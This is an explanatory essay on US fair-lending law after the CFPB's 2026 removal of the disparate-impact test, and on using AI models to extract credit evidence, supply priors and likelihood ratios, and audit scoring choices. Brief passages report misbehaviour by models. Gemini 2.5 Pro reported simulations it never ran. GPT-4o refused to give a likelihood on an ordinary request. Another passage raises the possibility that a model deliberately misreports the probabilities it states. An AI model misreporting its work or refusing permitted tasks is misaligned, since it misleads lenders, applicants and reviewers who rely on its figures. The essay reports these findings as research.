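US credit regulation long dealt with unequal results without requiring any error rates to match. From 1977, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", which lawyers usually call disparate impact. Under this test, a lending practice could be illegal even if it looked neutral and the lender did not intend to discriminate. If a practice had a disproportionately bad effect on a protected group, the lender had to show that it met a legitimate business need that less unequal means could not reasonably meet as well.

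Suppose two scores predict default equally well, but a lender would refuse 30% of Black applicants using the first and 20% using the second. Under the effects test, the lender would have struggled to defend using the first score. If the first score predicted default much better, the lender might have had a defence. How much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller gap in refusal rates between groups was therefore a matter of judgment.

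On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, published a rule that removed the test. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaces the reference to the test with a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for it. Neutral criteria are now illegal only if they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and are "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of those characteristics.

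In its official commentary on credit scoring, the Bureau also deleted a warning that neutral factors in a score could be challenged under the effects test. It kept the ban on using race or sex as a variable and the statement that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively". Other parts of the rule narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and stop for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

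The Bureau argued mainly from the wording of the 1974 credit Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers unequal effects, relying heavily on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to the results of an action. The credit Act has no such phrase. The Bureau said that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied only on committee reports from Congress. It also said that the test could push lenders to consider race when they design their policies, which would raise constitutional problems.

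Opponents replied that a 1976 Senate report left courts free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. They added that the Supreme Court had found liability for unequal effects in a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and has no wording about results. The Bureau answered that this section is accompanied by an exemption that would make no sense without such liability. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted the effects test under the credit Act and two have assumed without deciding that it applies, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

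Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Many commenters said that intentional discrimination is hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that intentional use of proxies remains illegal and that liability for effects could discourage lenders from using AI to expand credit. That reply does not address a model that learns a proxy for race by itself. The model has no intentions, so an applicant would have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate.

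Industry commenters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders may still estimate the racial make-up of their applicants to check for unequal effects. The Bureau declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It gave mainly legal reasons for the rule and said that policy cannot override the law. The rule therefore gives little guidance to lenders that want to know whether their scores are fair.

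### Which laws still reach unequal effects

The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, and the CFPB's rule does not change state laws. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the rule will probably most affect credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some small-business credit, which the Act does not cover.

An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to eliminate liability for unequal effects as far as possible, and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026 (Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The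 Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new rule on unequal effects, claiming that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

The federal rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and faces two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the community group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the plaintiffs may struggle to show that the rule harms them directly enough for them to sue. The alliance lost a case over federal housing regulations on that ground in 2018.

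The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau. If the Court held that the Act does not cover unequal effects, a later Bureau could not restore the test by regulation, and Congress would have to change the law.

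## Letting an AI model supply the inputs

In the examples so far, people entered the facts in each file, and the numbers in the score came from counting cases or asking an expert. An AI model can now fill in the score's fields from an applicant's documents or supply a prior. It can also rate the strength of a piece of evidence, either by giving a likelihood ratio or by choosing a phrase such as "strong support" that software converts into one.

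The clearest public examples of AI reading documents come from business lending. AI agents at First Internet Bank of Indiana cut the time needed for compliance review of applicants for government-backed small-business loans by 87%, from eight to ten hours to less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). EY's *How AI modernizes commercial loan document review* (2026) describes a similar project at an unnamed global bank, though EY is a consultancy with an interest in such projects looking good. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks now have AI rate business borrowers and draft loan memos, and that their internal rules often haven't caught up.

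For stating priors and judging evidence, most of the published evidence comes from experiments, several of them on medical data.

### When an AI model reads the file

Suppose the lender's staff used to read every credit file and record any missed payment, and the developer calculated the likelihood ratio of 6 from their records. The lender then switches to an AI model that reports a missed payment for 85% of the applicants who have one (its sensitivity) and reports none for 90% of the applicants who have none (its specificity). Among 2,000 applicants, the numbers are as follows.

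| AI model's report | Will default | Will repay | All | Share who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 110 | 315 | 425 | 25.9% |
| No missed payment | 90 | 1,485 | 1,575 | 5.7% |
| All applicants | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 10% |

The report flags 55% of defaulters and 17.5% of repayers, so its likelihood ratio is about 3.1. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 3.1 gives a 26% probability of default. The lender would have refused the applicant at 40%, but 26% is below the threshold of one third, so the applicant should get the loan.

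The model's report of a missed payment is weaker evidence than a missed payment itself, because 170 of the 425 applicants it flagged haven't missed one. The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to whether the applicant will default. If it misread the files of future defaulters more often than other files, the ratio would change again.

A lender that keeps the old weight of 6 will refuse all 425 flagged applicants. If each repaid loan counts as 1 and each default as −2, the lender earns 1,305, compared with 1,460 when staff read the files. It would have earned 1,400 by lending to everyone, so it now does worse with the score than without it, even though the formula is the same and the AI model is right about most files.

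Better detection would not help much. Even if the model caught every missed payment, the ratio would rise only to 3.4, because 85% of applicants have clean records and a 10% error rate among them produces many false reports. To justify a refusal, the model would need a specificity of about 97%. The lender could instead have staff check the 425 flagged files and refuse only the applicants who had missed a payment. It would earn 1,451, nearly as much as before, and its staff would read about a fifth of the files.

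The developer can find the right weight without knowing the model's sensitivity or specificity. The AI model can read old files whose outcomes the lender knows, and the developer can count how often it reports a missed payment among defaulters and among repayers. The developer has to repeat the count whenever the model or its instructions change. If a new version raised the specificity to 98%, the ratio would be 5.0, the applicant's probability of default would be 36%, and the lender should refuse the loan again.

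The Dutch probation service made a similar mistake with human readers when it applied Swedish weights to answers its officers gave under different definitions.

How often the AI model misreads a file is a factual question, but what it should report as a missed payment is partly a value judgment, which the lender may make in a line of the prompt, the written instructions to the model. "Flag any late payment" will catch someone whose bank processed a transfer a day late, while "flag payments more than 30 days late" will miss some early signs of trouble. As with the tumours that are hard to classify, somebody has to decide which mistake to make more often when an entry is doubtful.

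The lender also decides how much to spend on reading unusual documents correctly. Suppose the model wrongly reports a missed payment in 5% of clean files with standard bank statements and 20% of those with handwritten or foreign-language ones. With the old weight, the lender would refuse 13% of the repayers in the first group and 26.5% in the second, even if both groups had the same payment histories.

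### Asking a model for a prior

A lender with 1,000 past loans can calculate a base rate from its own defaults, so it doesn't need one from an AI model. A model's prior is more useful when records are scarce, as with the new loan product that had only 20 borrowers.

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, tested Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model, language models that were current in mid-2025 but have since been replaced by newer ones. One task was to suggest priors for a regression that predicts coronary artery disease from six facts, including age, sex and cholesterol. Each language model had to give a best guess for each coefficient and a spread around it. It also had to propose at least two sets of priors, such as a moderately informative set and a more cautious one,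 and state how much confidence each set deserved.

All three models got the direction of every effect right. For example, they all expected a higher risk for men than for women. They were less reliable on the sizes, assuming a much stronger effect of age than the patient data showed and underestimating the effect of sex. The table gives the average distance between each set of priors and what the data alone suggested, where zero would be a perfect match.

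| Model | Moderately informative priors | Weakly informative priors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 |

Each model assigned 60% or 65% of its confidence to the moderately informative set, but for Claude and Gemini the cautious set was closer to the data. ChatGPT's cautious priors were so wide that they contributed almost no information. They were also centred on zero, so they didn't indicate whether age raises the risk, although ChatGPT's other answers did.

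Excess confidence in a prior limits how much new data can change the estimate. For the new loan product, where 4 of 20 borrowers had defaulted, a 10% prior with the weight of 20 earlier loans gave an estimate of 15%. If an AI model supplied the same 10% with the weight of 200 loans, the estimate would be 24 out of 220, or 11%, so the early defaults would barely change it.

A prior that disagrees with the data isn't always wrong, as Riegler and colleagues acknowledge. Their data came from hospital patients, among whom age may separate the sick from the healthy less well than it does in the general population. The models' priors may have applied to a different population. A developer can reduce this risk by naming the population in the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt chooses the comparison group.

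The prompt also told the models to simulate consulting the literature, and their answers cited well-known heart studies. Those citations make a prior look researched, but a reviewer still has to check whether the studies support the prior's value.

### LEAP: judging one item at a time

When a language model reads a whole file and gives a probability, nobody can tell which fact produced it. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-step forecasting system that splits the estimate into the parts of Bayes' rule.

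1. A language model with search tools collects evidence, all of it dated before a fixed cut-off.
2. The system sets a prior. It calculates the prior from past data if there is a reliable series. Otherwise it asks the language model, with no evidence in view and with an instruction not to rely on any particular evidence. If there is no reliable base rate either, it uses a deliberately neutral prior.
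3. The language model judges each item of evidence in a separate call. It sees the question and that one item, without the other items or a running total. It returns a label for how the item bears on each possible answer, and a short key that identifies the item's original source.
4. Software groups the items that have the same source key and keeps one from each group.
5. A fixed table converts each label into probabilities.
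6. Software combines the prior and the converted labels with Bayes' rule, without asking the language model again. It then repeats the calculation with each item left out in turn, to show how much that item contributed.

These are some of the entries in the conversion table for questions where each answer can be true or false on its own.

| Judgment | Probability of the evidence if the answer is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio |
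|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Strong support | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5.7 |
| Strong opposition | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Support from an automatic check | 0.995 | 0.005 | 199 |

In the loan example, the system would start from the base rate of 10%, and the language model would judge how strongly the missed payment supports default. If it chose "strong support", the odds would be 1/9 × 5.7, a probability of 39%, and the lender would refuse the loan. This is close to the correct 40% only because 5.7 happens to be close to 6, the correct likelihood ratio. Using 90% or more of the available credit has a likelihood ratio of 4 in the lender's records, which gives a probability of 31% and an approval. If the model called that "strong support" too, the applicant would get 39% and be refused.

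### Choices in the prompt and the conversion table

Chen and colleagues fixed the numbers in the conversion table before their final tests and did not adjust them for individual questions or models. This kept them from tuning the numbers to the test answers, but 0.85 and 0.15 were still chosen by convention, not by counting cases. The table below shows how the estimate for the applicant with a missed payment changes when one setting changes. It omits LEAP's smaller adjustments, such as shrinking a judgment when repeated calls disagree.

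| Setting | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| 10% prior, "strong" means 0.85 against 0.15 | 39% |
| "Strong" means 0.80 against 0.20 | 31% |
| All evidence counts half as much | 21% |
| All evidence counts twice as much | 78% |
| The same missed payment appears in two documents with different source keys | 78% |
| Neutral prior of 50% because nobody supplied a base rate | 85% |

The rows for half and double strength use settings that Chen and colleagues tried. Their average results hardly changed, with a main accuracy score of 0.718 at half strength, 0.728 at normal strength and 0.721 at double strength. The setting still moves this applicant from 21% to 78%, though a developer who saw only the averages could reasonably conclude that it doesn't matter. A stable average over many questions is weak evidence that a particular person's result is stable.

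The 50% prior in this example treats the applicant as five times as likely to default as the lender's average applicant, even though it looks cautious. Paternity testing uses the same prior by convention, and here it can enter a score because a field was empty.

Most of these settings are factual, in that more data would settle the number. A lender could find out, for example, how often defaulters and repayers receive the label "strong support". Others are harder to classify. LEAP limits how far any one item can move the estimate, which protects against a single misread document but sometimes gives too little weight to a decisive one. The right balance between those errors depends on how harmful each would be. The prompt contains choices of the same kind, such as whether to ask about any missed payment or about a loss to the lender.

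Lund and Iyer object to jurors using an expert's likelihood ratio. Their objection also applies to a lender that multiplies its own prior by a ratio from someone else's model.

### How well LEAP worked

Chen and colleagues tested LEAP on 347 questions with five models from late 2025 and 2026, most of them low-cost versions: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model picked the right answer more often with LEAP than when it read the same evidence all at once, by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points.

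Calibration improved more. On a subset of 60 questions, the average gap between GPT-5.4-mini's confidence in its answers and its accuracy fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. When asked to identify a cathedral from a few clues, the model assigned 85% probability to the wrong one if it read everything together, while LEAP assigned 54% to the right one.

The prior mattered most. Removing it widened the calibration gap to 21 points, worse than the gap from asking for a single overall judgment. Adding the same prior to the single overall judgment narrowed that method's gap only to 15 points, so separating the evidence also helped.

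The questions covered sports results, share prices and facts that take some searching to find. None concerned loans, patients or defendants. The tests support splitting up the judgment more than they support using these particular numbers to score people.

### Counting the same thing twice

LEAP hides the evidence from the model when asking it for a prior, because Bayes' rule would count the evidence twice if the prior already included it. A likelihood ratio can also mistakenly include the base rate. Both mistakes are easy to make with a language model, which will give a plausible number for either quantity.

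| What the model was thinking of | Calculation | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| The right quantities | 1/9 × 6 | 40% |
| It saw the missed payment before stating the "prior" | 2/3 × 6 | 80% |
| It gave the odds of default when asked for the likelihood ratio | 1/9 × 2/3 | 7% |

The missed payment counts twice in the second row, and the low base rate counts twice in the third. A reviewer who saw only the final figure of 7% would have no reason to suspect a mistake, since most applicants are low risks.

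An officer's opinion can cause the same problem. Suppose a loan officer reads about the missed payment, decides that the applicant is a bad risk and says so in the prompt. The opinion is evidence only to the extent that the officer knows something that isn't in the file. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tested whether language models make this distinction. They asked models for a prior, likelihoods and a posterior so they could check each answer against Bayes' rule. They then added an opinion, attributed either to an unnamed third party or to the user. They found robust evidence that users' opinions shifted the models' probabilities, and in models that already reacted too strongly to evidence, the shift usually increased the error. Their tasks were forecasting conversations and judging morality and cultural norms, but a lender could run the same check with a fictional officer's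 opinion.

A model may also have learned the outcome. If it reads a five-year-old loan file from a company that later failed publicly, it may have already read about the failure in training. Its "prior" would then be close to 100%, and a test on past loans would make it look far better than it will be on new ones. Telling the model to ignore what happened doesn't guarantee that the knowledge won't affect the number. The old file may also reveal the outcome, for instance if it contains a letter from a debt collector.

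The usual protection is to test only on events that happened after the model's training data ends. Chen and colleagues did this by choosing models with early enough cut-off dates and checking the date of every document. But 190 of their 347 questions came from the fact-finding collections GAIA and BrowseComp, whose answers already existed. A date limit on searches can't show that those answers were absent from a model's training data. The results do not depend on these questions, though, as the calibration gap still fell by half, from about 21 to 10 points, on the forecasting questions in the 60-question subset.

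LEAP's source keys keep it from overcounting repeated reports of one fact. Without them, the calibration gap in the subset was 16 points instead of 9. The keys can't correct for different facts that share a cause, such as the overlapping signs of financial stress in a credit file. LEAP would count each of these signs in full, whereas a regression fitted to past loans would not.

### Likelihood ratios of infinity

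Asking a language model directly for the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio can produce a ratio that no later evidence can outweigh. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave models a task that other psychologists had given to people. A man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, then estimates it again after being told that one of the two recently performed surgery. It also estimates what share of male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery.

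Vitali and Banaji collected 420 responses each from GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025 version). In 99% to 100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. Dividing by zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the person who performed surgery is certainly the doctor, whatever the prior was. The answers varied so little that the researchers could not rely on the statistical method used for the original human participants.

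Zero is an understandable answer, because nurses rarely perform surgery, but in a score it means complete certainty. If a model gave zero as the share of repayers with some entry in their file, every applicant with that entry would be scored at a 100% risk of default, and even fifteen years of perfect payments could not lower it. Scorecard developers avoid this by smoothing, and LEAP avoids it by capping the likelihood ratio at about 200, which would leave an applicant with a 10% prior at 96%.

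The order of the questions also changed the answers. When Claude estimated the shares first, all 210 of its final probabilities were exactly 100%. When it gave its prior and final probabilities first, the final probabilities varied, with a median of 95%. Order also affected GPT-4o and, less strongly, the human participants. A developer who rearranges a prompt could therefore change a score without noticing.

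The same experiments bear on how training puts values into a model's numbers. Vitali and Banaji asked the models to assess a person who had given the same statistically sound answer as the models had. The models condemned that person's competence or morality, as people did, but to a greater extent. GPT-4o also refused to give one of the likelihoods until the researchers changed the prompt. Developers train language models partly on which answers people find acceptable. That is reasonable for a general assistant, but a model asked for a base rate for men and women might then give the number its developer would be comfortable publishing. If a lender has one model propose weights and another review them, the reviewing model could also object to an accurate number because it sounds prejudiced. Whether to use such a number is a value judgment that the lender or lawmakers should make openly.

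Both models are old by current standards, and newer ones may answer differently. The test is easy enough to repeat on whichever model a lender plans to use.

### Stated probabilities and actual choices

Even a sensible-looking probability may be a poor summary of what influences the model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this by asking a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

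If the stated probability included everything the model had extracted from the facts, the model's decision would add no information about the case. Suppose a model gives each of 100 loan applicants a 30% risk of default, and 30 of them default, so the probability is calibrated. Suppose it also recommends refusing 40 of the 100, and 20 of those 40 default, compared with 10 of the other 60. Its recommendations then separate a group with a 50% risk from one with a 17% risk, a difference that the stated 30% didn't show.

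Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations, the model's decision contained information about the true condition that its stated probability lacked. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction was 5% or 6% for the other models, and the uncertainty range included zero for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at its lower setting.

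The strongest models' probabilities are therefore usable but incomplete. A lender that applies its own threshold to a model's stated risk can expect its decision to differ sometimes from the same model's recommendation. Passing the test also would not prove that a model sincerely holds the probability it states, because, as Yamin and colleagues note, the test could not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated enough system.

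### Leaving the multiplication to the model

A developer might give the language model the prior and the evidence and let it work out the posterior. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models give their own prior when somebody proposes an answer:

final log odds = w × prior log odds + weight of the new evidence

A rational reasoner has a w of 1. On arithmetic problems, nine open models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families had values between 0.20 and 0.65, which means they underweighted their priors. They did so more when the proposed answer came from a software tool than when a user typed it.

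A model that treated the loan this way would multiply the prior of −2.20 by between 0.20 and 0.65 before adding 1.79 for the missed payment, and would estimate the risk at between 59% and 79% instead of 40%. This error has the same form as base-rate neglect in people. The loan figures are only an illustration, because the experiment used proposed answers to sums and a model may treat a base rate for loans differently.

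Kawada and Kellis also found that, on logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when they had to solve the problem. So a lender that asks a model to verify a document can't assume that a failed check will affect the model's final number.

The wording and format of a request also affect the probabilities a model gives. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and several other models 4,975 questions from science and reasoning tests, before and after supplying extra evidence. A simple formula fairly accurately described how the probabilities changed, but its main coefficient, which would be 1 under Bayes' rule, varied with the prompt and how the evidence was presented.

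Newer results are more favourable. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a fictional protein to classify, along with the prior and all the likelihoods. Models that answered immediately did badly. When the 2026 models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 used a reasoning mode to work through the problem first, their answers almost exactly matched Bayes' rule. The 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro could also handle a version too complicated for an exact formula, provided it could run its own code. Without that tool, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run.

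Filbry and colleagues think that their results may make rigid frameworks for updating probabilities unnecessary. For scoring people, giving up those frameworks would be a bad choice, because the multiplication takes one line of ordinary code that gives the same result every time and that anyone can inspect. The experiments conflict less than they seem to, since models do well when they are given the prior and the likelihoods, and less well when they have to draw a prior from their own training and weigh it against new evidence. Getting good priors and likelihoods is harder than multiplying them.

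Filbry and colleagues also found a weakness in LEAP's use of separate calls. When they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and rule they tested. A model might give a 60% chance that an applicant will default and a 50% chance that the same applicant will repay. Within one conversation, the contradictions fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4. Separate calls prevent the model from counting evidence twice, but the model then can't keep its answers consistent. A developer can reduce the problem by asking for both probabilities of a likelihood ratio in the same call, while still showing the model only one item of evidence.

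### The case for AI inputs

These problems have to be weighed against the mistakes of the people an AI model would replace. Staff who recorded risk bands by hand for US federal prisoners got more than 20% of them wrong, and the ratio of 6 in the loan example already includes any mistakes by the lender's staff. An AI reader with 85% sensitivity may be better or worse than those staff, and the lender can measure both on the same sample of files.

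Consistency is one advantage. A lender can keep the model version, prompt and settings fixed, so an applicant's result depends less on who opens the file. Chen and colleagues ran each of their tests five times, and the scores typically varied by about one percentage point between runs. Consistent errors are still dangerous, because the same misreading affects everyone with the same kind of document, but they are easier to find and correct than the scattered errors of many clerks.

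AI can also widen the range of facts a score uses. People with thin credit files often have rent receipts or bank statements that scorecard developers haven't had the staff to read. If a model extracts that information accurately, the lender can better distinguish good borrowers in that group from bad ones. The evidence from banks is mixed so far. Spiegel (2026), in *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending*, reports that banks that use AI more intensively tend to earn higher returns on assets, but also have higher shares of problem loans and devote a smaller share of their lending to small businesses. The suggested explanation is that AI helps with hard data such as credit scores and financial statements, while small-business loans rely more on personal relationships. These are correlations, so AI may not be the cause, but they are a reason to check whether a system that reads more documents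 reaches more borrowers.

The strongest argument for AI inputs is that they force people to write down their assumptions. A loan officer who thinks a missed payment is "pretty bad" has a likelihood ratio in mind that nobody can inspect. LEAP's ratio is 5.7, in a table that anyone with access can read, change and test. When LEAP forecast Apple's highest share price on a particular day, its records showed that it had discarded an analyst's figure of $190 for being eight standard deviations from the prior. A reviewer can see that this was right, because the figure was a long-term target and not a forecast for that day. The records would also show if the same rule discarded a true but unusual fact, which it could.

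Counts can also replace written assumptions. The lender can take several thousand old files, remove names and any documents written after the loan decision, and have the model label the evidence. If the model uses "strong support" for 55% of the applicants who defaulted and 17.5% of those who repaid, the label has a likelihood ratio of 3.1, whatever "strong" was supposed to mean. The developer can then replace the 5.7 with a number from the lender's own borrowers, though somebody still has to approve it.

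## Testing whether contested choices change the decision

A lender, a regulator and a consumer group often don't need to agree on the right prior, evidence weight and threshold. If every value that any of them would defend leads to the same decision about an applicant, their disagreement doesn't affect that person. An audit can find the applicants it does affect in five steps.

1. List every number that affects the score or the decision, including software defaults and other settings that nobody remembers choosing.
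2. Record where each number came from and why someone chose it.
3. Give each number a range, from the lowest value an informed person would defend to the highest, with a reason for each end.
4. Recompute the decision for each case in every combination of those values.
5. Report which cases change and which numbers change them.

### The loan example

Suppose the AI model reports a missed payment in an applicant's file. The first three steps might produce this record.

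| Number | Current value and source | Other end of the range | Reason for the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10%, from all past applicants | 5% | The default rate among existing customers |
| Likelihood ratio | 6, from files that staff read | 3.1 | The AI model sometimes reports missed payments that never happened |
| Threshold | One third, because a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns | 20% | A default may cost four times as much |

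The fourth step gives eight combinations.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Threshold 20% | Threshold one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 | 14% | Lend | Lend |
| 5% | 6 | 24% | Refuse | Lend |
| 10% | 3.1 | 26% | Refuse | Lend |
| 10% | 6 | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |

Four of the eight combinations lead to refusal. That proportion depends on which values the auditor includes, so it doesn't mean refusal has a 50% chance of being right. Adding the 13.3% default rate among new customers as a third prior would change the proportion to seven out of twelve.

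The choice of threshold doesn't change the decision for applicants with a 14% or 40% risk of default, so people who disagree about how bad a default is can still agree on those applicants once they know which row applies. At 24% or 26%, they can agree on the risk and still disagree about whether to approve the loan.

The lender can find out which row applies by checking two facts. Its records show whether the applicant is already a customer, and staff can open the file to see whether the missed payment is real.

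| What the lender finds | Risk of default | Threshold 20% | Threshold one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customer, real missed payment | 24% | Refuse | Lend |
| New customer, real missed payment | 48% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Existing customer, clean file | 2.3% | Lend | Lend |
| New customer, clean file | 6.4% | Lend | Lend |

Only the decision about the existing customer with a real missed payment still depends on the threshold. That dispute is also partly factual, since the lender can check its accounts to see whether a default costs it two or four times what a repaid loan earns.

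Changing one number at a time can miss combinations of changes that alter the decision. An auditor who started from a prior of 5%, a ratio of 3.1 and a threshold of one third would find that no single change leads to refusal, but changing any two of the numbers does.

The contested choices don't change the decision for about four fifths of applicants. The AI model reports no missed payment for this group, so their risk is between 2.3% and 5.7% across the same ranges, and they all get the loan in every combination.

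A real scorecard may have 30 weights, and two values for each would give about a billion combinations. The weights also depend on one another, so setting them all to their highest values could produce a score that no data would support. Instead of varying the weights directly, an auditor can rebuild the whole score under different reasonable design choices. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) did this in *One Model Many Scores* for a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They combined nine design choices in 61,440 ways and measured the gap in error rates between racial groups each time. Two choices, including their interaction, explained about 77% of the variation in that gap: the cut-off for action and the method of splitting the data into training and test sets, which few people would have thought to contest. A random 1% of the combinations identified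 the most important choices almost as well as the full set, so an audit of this kind need not test every combination.

### The proposal in *Forks Over Knives*

In *Forks Over Knives*, Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar audit for tools that predict reoffending. They call it predictive inconsistency when equally justifiable design choices give the same person different scores. They did not run the audit on any data, so they cannot say how many people's scores would change.

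In a 1995 study of a tool for predicting violence, 15% of people committed a new violent crime within 3.5 years, 31% within 6 years and 43% within 10. If other facts about a man multiply his odds by 1.5, his estimated risk is 21% over 3.5 years, 40% over 6 years and 53% over 10. In *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case, a tool with three risk categories rated a man as high-risk for sexual reoffending, while STATIC-99R, which has five, rated him as average.

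Under the proposal, data scientists, lawyers and criminologists would agree which choices are reasonable at each stage, from defining reoffending to filling in missing answers. They would also set a minimum accuracy. People likely to be scored, or their representatives, could challenge the list of choices. The auditors would then score the same sample of people with every resulting version of the tool and plot the spread of each person's results. A judge could see whether nearly all versions rated a defendant as high-risk or only a few did. If the spread was unreasonably wide, the agency could decline to score that person or stop using the tool.

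Greene and colleagues also describe how agencies often adjust a finished tool's predictions until the spread of risk looks the way they want or expect, although they have only a vague idea of the true spread. Such an audit should expose these adjustments. The motive can be practical, since a tool that rates 90% of people on probation as high-risk doesn't help an agency decide whom to supervise closely.

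Suppose the lender's managers expect a default rate of 5%, so they halve every score. The average score falls from 10% to 5%, and the score of an applicant with a confirmed missed payment falls from 40% to 20%, so that applicant gets the loan. Yet 60 of the 150 people like that applicant will still default. The Dutch probation service also multiplied every OxRec prediction by one factor, but its target came from records of reoffending. The two adjustments would look alike in the software, so the auditor has to ask where the target came from and recompute the decisions without the adjustment.

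### Equally accurate models that disagree

Other researchers have measured how often models with similar overall accuracy disagree about individuals, a disagreement they call predictive multiplicity. A refused loan applicant could reasonably object that an equally accurate model would have approved them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research showing that predictions vary most near the boundary between two decisions, and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

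Small datasets are one cause of unstable individual predictions. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used records of 40,830 people who had had a heart attack to predict death within 30 days. They rebuilt the model 500 times on random resamples of the records. Patients with a 20% predicted risk in the original model had predicted risks of about 15% to 25% in the rebuilt models. When they started from only 500 patients, that range was about 0 to 80%. The small model still ranked patients slightly better than the large one, putting 82% of pairs in the right order rather than 80%, so a check of overall performance would not have revealed the problem.

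Larger datasets don't remove disagreements between different kinds of model. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared predictions of heart disease and stroke using the records of 3.6 million patients in England. The University of Manchester's *revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients* reports that 223,815 of them had a risk above 7.5% on QRISK, a score British doctors use, and that 57.8% of these would fall below that threshold with machine learning. But many of the machine learning models couldn't allow for patients who leave a practice before their records show a heart attack, which makes risks look too low. An auditor should exclude a model with a known defect like this, because informed people would not defend it.

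A narrower comparison gives a better idea of reasonable disagreement. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* compared QRISK3 with a model that also allowed for differences between medical practices. Of the patients whom QRISK3 put at 8.5% to 9.5% risk, 20% moved above a 10% treatment threshold under the second model. Of those it put at 10.5% to 11.5%, 24% moved below the threshold.

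*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases to build 78 points-based models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most of the people on whom the models disagreed were close to the threshold.

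The 78 models often weighted the same facts very differently, so people can disagree about weights and still agree about most individuals. But all the models used the same type of formula and counted a new prison sentence within five years as reoffending, so the true share of people affected by contestable choices could be higher than 30%.

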